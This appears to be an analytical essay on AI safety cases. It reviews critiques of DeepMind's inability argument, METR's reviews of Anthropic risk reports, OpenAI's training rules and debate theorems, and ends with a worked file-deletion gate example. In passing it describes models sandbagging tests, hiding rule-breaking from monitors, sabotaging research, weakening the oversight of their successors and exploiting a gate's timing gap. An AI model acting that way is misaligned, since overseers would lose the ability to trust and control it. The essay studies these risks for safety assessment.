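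Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's loss meets it, and one case is enough to refute a claim that uses "cannot". But DeepMind could reply that a day of crashed computers did not significantly harm humanity. Without an agreed threshold, neither side can show that the other is wrong.

DeepMind could also limit the premise to deliberate sabotage, which is what its paragraph discusses. Accidents are weaker evidence against that version, because they show that a harmful change can get through but not that a saboteur could find one at will. Companies release huge numbers of updates, and the public hears about the few that go badly wrong. But a model that writes a large share of a company's code has far more chances to sabotage it than any employee, as DeepMind acknowledged in its list of defeaters.

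The reviewers mention a better counter-example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on positions that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden behind fictitious trades. He deliberately deceived the people who were supposed to check his work, and the loss was well over $1 billion. It is debatable whether this took top human-level stealth, but he was a fairly junior trader.

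The premise therefore does not hold for everyone. DeepMind could still defend a weaker premise, for example that ordinary oversight stops most sabotage by people of ordinary skill. The safety case would then need an estimate of how often oversight fails, which the published version does not include.

### What the tests support

When a model does badly on a test of a dangerous ability, the result is much like a failed attack on a defence. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring it out. The reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

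$$\frac{\Pr[\text{result} \mid \text{the model lacks the ability}]}{\Pr[\text{result} \mid \text{the model has the ability}]}.$$

Suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails 50% of the time because the test also requires persistence and skill with tools. One failure then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which raises the probability that the model lacks situational awareness from 50% to about 66%. Nine independent failures would give a combined ratio of about 320 and raise the probability to 99.7%. But nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests check whether the model realises that it has to change a configuration file to finish its task. If all nine measure one skill, the combined ratio could be close to 1.9.

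The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. One requires the model to break a rule and hide that it did so, and the other requires it to word prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. The other three depend heavily on planning or persuasion. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which does little to support a claim of inability.

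Barrett and colleagues conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities as tested, and weakly support the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They report no ratios of their own because the inputs would be too subjective. They say the exercise helped them examine the evidence, but its results were not directly useful.

The reviewers then developed three counter-cases. In the first, they argue that the tests can't establish inability. A model that understands its situation might fail on purpose (sandbagging), so a poor score on an awareness test is convincing only if the model lacks the awareness to fake it. They object that DeepMind gave no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. It's hard to see how anyone could prove that, but DeepMind could at least have trained or prompted the model to score as high as possible and reported the results.

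Another objection in the same counter-case is that engineers often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To show this at 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one per second. This objection is too broad, because it would also rule out a small chatbot that nobody considers dangerous. People trust the small chatbot because it is far from having the abilities needed to cause severe harm. The objection becomes more serious as models approach those abilities.

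The second counter-case is that human oversight can fail because reviewers get tired, trust AI too much and can't read everything it produces. If AI also writes the monitoring software, a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors.

In the third, the reviewers argue that testing the product is not enough, because the case does not cover the company's own procedures. For example, DeepMind would need to control updates to the model, since results for one version may not hold for the next. It would also need to give someone the authority to stop a deployment.

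The review also arrived too late to affect the original decision, if the case ever supported one. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it as research. DeepMind intended the case to cover immediate successors for four months, but the review appeared almost a year after the case did. The reviewers say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions of the system and its hazards before doing anything else.

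### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic, whose published risk reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

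METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate. One problem was a staff survey, because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. METR published two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

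That possibility became the main issue in the next report. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

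The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it suggested more precision than the evidence allowed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's later estimate that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Data this uncertain cannot be used to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

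The wording also has to specify whether the factor measures all acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). A company could then be at about two when all causes are counted but below two when only AI is.

Despite the understatement, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July was low. But they think those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The exact wording matters when a company's safety rules depend on whether it has crossed such a threshold.

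For its November assessment, METR had about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff about fifteen times, examined internal data and took no payment, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. Readers can check little of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR did at least list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

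Some of METR's reviews are less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. A reader should check for such limits before giving weight to the label "external review".

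A reviewer can read the argument carefully and still miss that a safeguard isn't running. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was the most serious disclosure in the report. The same kind of failure occurs when a privacy proof relies on noise that is never added to the data. The best check is to look at the logs. Barrett and colleagues ask developers for evidence that each control was active in the setting the safety case covers.

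In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi gives Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming information it did not have to reveal, presuming that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. An outside reader cannot test that presumption.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI proposed that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any of them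 should be able to veto the run. Managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

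An individual veto is a sensible rule because one doubtful manager can stop a run without persuading the others. It is also easy to write down. But all the managers work for the company that wants the model, and the Nimrod safety case passed through several organisations without anyone stopping it. OpenAI's rules would be stronger if outsiders could see the safety cases and the public knew how often managers used the veto.

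### How much of safety engineering fits AI?

Safety engineers disagree with many AI researchers about what a safety case should contain. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design. They list the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce it, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write the case once the model exists, and argue that the model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody would accept an aircraft engine on that basis. Engineers trust an engine because of the decisions behind its design, and testing is only one step.

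They also find mistakes in how AI researchers use the notation. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in the DeepMind case, which doesn't explain why a system that fails a test would also lack the ability in real use.

OpenAI says that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Nobody can yet predict from a training plan which dangerous abilities a model will have, whereas an engineer can calculate the stress on a turbine blade before anyone builds it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer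 that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

Both sides are partly right, because some methods transfer to AI more easily than others. A company can define its system, list hazards, control updates and set an expiry date without understanding how the network works. The DeepMind reviewers found faults in all of these areas, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Numerical risk targets are much harder to transfer. If a developer writes "one in a billion" without a way to measure it, the guarantee is still informal and only looks more precise.

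Feakins and colleagues are right that AI researchers can't justify safety cases by their record in other industries while dropping the methods behind that record. But their argument doesn't show that the full method would work for AI, and the record is mixed, since the RAF Nimrod that crashed in 2006 had a safety case.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and they criticise AI researchers for proposing to review a risk case alongside each safety case. The DeepMind review gives this proposal some support. Its counter-cases served much the same purpose as a risk case, and they included problems that were not on DeepMind's own list of defeaters, such as the lack of any procedure for checking an updated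 model.

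## Theorems used as evidence in a safety case

Most of the evidence in AI safety cases comes from tests. A company could use a theorem to cover situations it hasn't tested, but it would then need evidence from outside the proof that its AI agent, the training and the people who judge the agent's work all fit the theorem's premises.

### A safety case that relies on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such an argument with a hypothetical company whose AI agent does its AI research and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing work that would take humans one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

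People can't check all of this work, so the company trains the agent through debate. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is right, and they narrow the dispute until a person can judge the small piece that remains. The safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives correct answers almost all the time.
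3. Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

A theorem about debate mainly supports the claim that good play leads to correct answers, and it supports that claim only in part. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an infeasible process in which people judge every branch of every argument. The theorem is meant to show that debate gives roughly the same answers as this process. It can't show that those answers are true, because people may share a bias and some correct judgments are hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to run next.

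Buhl and colleagues label the gaps in their safety case sketch. They leave some boxes for evidence blank and don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch. One major gap is the lack of "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't deliberately avoiding good debating strategies to keep training from reinforcing them.

The sketch also partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases come too late, because its argument determines how the company trains the model and where the model runs.

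### The debate theorem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Their example is a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take impractically long. A dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who has to choose one to attack will probably choose a true one and lose.

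In their protocol, the prover splits a claim into parts, and the opponent, called the estimator, instead gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover picks a range at random, the estimate is probably off by only 10 points, and by about 1 point after another split into ten. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so the trick earns very little.

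The theorem compares the rewards for honesty and dishonesty. Suppose an argument has d levels, and an error in the estimates for the parts can grow by a factor of at most ρ at each level. On questions that meet the assumptions, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If a prover is right on only a share a of the questions, a good enough estimator can hold its average reward to

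$$\frac{a}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta ,$$

where η can be made as small as needed by using a larger estimator. Lying therefore costs the prover reward. If training gets close to the prover's best strategy against an estimator that responds well, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5ε of the questions, where ε is the slack allowed in the assumptions and the training.

### The 2025 version was wrong

The formulas above come from a corrected version dated July 2026. According to a footnote there, the main theorem in the earlier preprint was false. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as co-authors.

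The mistake concerned errors that occur together. Suppose a conclusion needs at least two of three pieces of evidence, and all three are true. If the estimator gives each piece a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of being false, so the error seems to shrink. But the estimator could also assign a 5% chance to each of the three cases in which exactly two pieces are false. Each piece still has a 10% chance of being false, while the conclusion now has a 15% chance. The original definition of stability ruled out this second assignment because it limited the error in each estimate given the answers before it. The corrected definition limits only the overall error for each piece.

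In this example ρ is 1.5, although the original theorem required errors to halve at each level. If the conclusion needs all three pieces to be true, ρ is 3. With nine levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about 1/58 if two of the three pieces are enough and 1/59,049 if all three are needed. With a reward as small as 1/59,049, the difference between honesty and lying would have almost no effect on training. Many ordinary proofs and plans need every piece to be true.

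Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, had already raised this limitation in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for non-specialists. Barnes admired the technical work but thought the paper's title "a bit misleading", because the stability condition excluded arguments in which errors add up.

The summary also describes the estimator as needing computing power comparable to the prover's. A reviewer can check this by putting numbers into the bound. With three parts per claim, nine levels, ρ at 1.5 and ε at 0.01, the bound allows the estimator's size to be over 4 trillion times the length of the question in bits, not counting an unspecified constant. The whole argument has only 19,683 final pieces. A trained estimator might need far less, but at this size the theorem doesn't show that.

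Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch before the protocol paper was published and cited it as "forthcoming". A real safety case should name the exact version of any theorem it uses, and someone should be responsible for watching for corrections. Using Lean while developing a proof does not replace a complete formal proof. The protocol paper's acknowledgements thank Lean for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs, but the paper still included the false theorem.

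### What the debate theorem assumes

| Assumption | How the researchers describe it | Evidence from trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors don't grow much from the parts of an argument to the whole | An open question, and a blank box in the safety case | None that settles it |
| The prover can answer every part of an honest argument | A condition of the theorem | Untested |
| The estimator knows what the prover knows | Irving says the result needs this and would fail against a much stronger prover | Untested |
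| Training gets close to the best possible play | Weak evidence, and no exploration guarantees | One attempt with small models failed |
| Human judges make no large systematic errors | Probably one of the hardest parts of the safety case | Mixed results from trial debates |
| Questions in real use resemble those in training | Further training should correct any drift | Untested for this system |

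Using several independent pieces of evidence for each claim can limit the growth of errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras warn that a judge can't confirm independence just by asking about each piece. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post about the 2025 version, gives a formula for the effect of a hidden correlation. By that formula, if errors have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces.

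The limit on a dishonest prover's reward doesn't depend on stability. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, reasoning that the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question. But the prover in the published protocol always gives an answer. A low average reward shows that training has failed overall but not which answers to reject, so the safety case would need a separate rule for deciding that.

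Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the prover and estimator together, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from a larger model, the parts of the argument had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

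Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes, and their experiments can't separate these explanations. They also trained the estimator on labels that larger models supplied for the individual claims, although the protocol doesn't reward it that way. They acknowledge that their results don't refute the theory, but the results do show that a company can't assume training will produce the behaviour the theorem describes.

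Other papers address the assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for a method with a single prover, because two debaters may differ in ability and both may be untruthful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should focus on what training can teach a model, which is the problem Guan and Hou ran into.

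### Measuring a premise

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proves facts about the software around a language model rather than the model itself. One certificate is for search systems that turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for documents with similar embeddings. Its theorem guarantees that if none of the listed rewordings of a query moves the query's embedding by more than 0.35, the query's similarity to any document changes by no more than 0.35.

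An embedding that gave every text the same numbers would pass this test perfectly but be useless. Koomullil therefore also requires edits that change the meaning to move the embedding farther than rewordings that keep it. This condition can easily fail for short questions. Adding "not" to "Which drugs are safe in pregnancy?" reverses the meaning with one word, while the rewording "What can an expectant mother take without risk?" shares almost no words with the original.

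Koomullil set pass marks in advance and measured how often the condition held for two embedding models:

| Text | Number tested | OpenAI's model (pass mark) | Open model (pass mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 209 | 29.7% (80%) | 19.6% (60%) |
| Long paragraphs | 64 | 100% (70%) | 98.4% (55%) |

This is a good way to report a conditional guarantee because readers can see that the condition usually failed for short questions and almost always held for long paragraphs, at least in this collection. Koomullil also proposes reporting the measurement with each query, so that a system can decline to answer when the condition fails. A hospital could then rule out the certificate for short typed questions and consider it for searching long records, after testing it on its own records.

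The certificate covers only the listed rewordings, each of which the software has already measured, so the theorem's contribution is coverage of every document. The certificate was also poor at predicting which rewordings would change the search results, even for long paragraphs. Koomullil treats the condition as a premise of the theorem in one place but correctly explains in another that the bound holds without it. The Lean proof takes the standard Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as an axiom, which is harmless here.

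A third experiment tested a program that checks an agent's actions before allowing them. The proof for this part uses no axioms, yet the program blocked only 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of the 95% target. It missed the rest because its hand-written rules didn't cover them. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 28%.

### Can anyone specify the world?

Some researchers want safety cases to rely much more on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate safety above some level of risk, because AI may soon be as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. In the talk *Provably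 Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further and says that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, as new drugs are. As an example of progress, he describes a small neural network that had learned to add. Software extracted the network's method as a program, and his team proved the program correct for all numbers.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that real-world domains such as biology, unlike addition, have no complete set of rules, so nobody can prove that an agent's advice will never help to cause an epidemic. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world, which nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks many papers on it substantially over-claim.

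Supporters answer that formal methods have spread slowly because proofs were hard to write, and that AI is changing this. Developments since 2024 support them on that point, as KAPPA's low costs show. But making proofs easier to write doesn't improve the model of biology they rely on. A world model can allow for uncertainty and give a bound on risk instead of certainty, although someone then has to justify the probabilities.

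Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, partly because even a simplified form of checking meaning is NP-complete. This objection is weaker than Dickson's because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a developer may be able to design a system that avoids them.

Guarantees seem most realistic where engineers control the part of the world the guarantee covers. For example, they can list every way a program could delete a file on their own server, but not every way a paragraph could influence its reader.

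### Checking the logic and calculating confidence

Safety engineers have long disagreed about how formal a safety argument should be. In a 2015 survey of proposals to write safety arguments in formal logic, Patrick Graydon doubted that the benefits had been shown to outweigh the drawbacks. One danger is that fewer people can read a formal argument, and those who can't include the engineers most likely to spot a missing hazard.

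In 2013, John Rushby, who later co-developed Assurance 2.0, defended formal checking by separating doubt about whether the reasoning is valid from doubt about whether people know enough about the system and its surroundings. Software can check the reasoning, so people can concentrate on the second doubt, which Rushby considered the harder problem.

These views are compatible. A formal check of the debate safety case could confirm that the four claims together imply the conclusion, but the missing exploration guarantees would be another premise. Publishing an ordinary-language version alongside the formal one would address much of Graydon's concern.

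Graydon and Michael Holloway also examined methods for calculating overall confidence in a safety argument. In 2017 they reported that supporters of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer rather than evidence that the method worked in practice. They showed that the proposed methods could give implausible answers in other cases.

For example, if nine premises have 99% confidence and a tenth has none, the simple average is 89%, even if the argument fails without the tenth. Multiplying can also mislead, because it assumes the claims are independent. If each of the four claims in the debate case had a 90% chance of being true, multiplying would give 66%, but the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the claims are related. A reviewer should ask for this range and ask which premise is weakest.

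### A worked entry

Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete old files on a shared server. A small program, the gate, checks every request. The entry in the safety case could read:

In one example safety case, the claim is that, until 31 March, the agent cannot delete any file outside its project folder on this server. The supporting theorem is that, for every request, the gate permits a deletion only if the file is inside the project folder when the gate checks it. Lean has verified the proof for version 1.4 of the gate, using only Lean's three standard axioms. The safety case does not cover overwriting files or deleting useful files inside the folder.

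| Assumption | Evidence | Withdraw the claim if |
|---|---|---|
| Every deletion passes through the gate | The agent's account has no permission to delete files, and outside testers failed to get around the gate in five days | The server's log shows a deletion that the gate didn't approve |
| The formal rule for "inside the folder" matches what staff mean | Two engineers read the rule and tried 200 file names, including links to other folders | Anyone finds an approved name that leads outside |
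| The server runs the version that Lean verified | The server compares the program's fingerprint at every start | The fingerprints differ |
| Nobody moves or replaces the file between the check and the deletion | 10,000 rapid test requests without a failure | Any test or incident shows a switch |

The server's owner, who doesn't work on the agent, decides whether to restore the claim. Until then, the gate refuses all deletions.

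The evidence for the last assumption is the weakest. Testing 10,000 requests without a failure suggests a failure rate below about 0.03% for similar requests, but an agent trying to exploit the delay could choose when to act. The company would do better to make the gate lock the file before checking it, and then extend the proof to cover the deletion.
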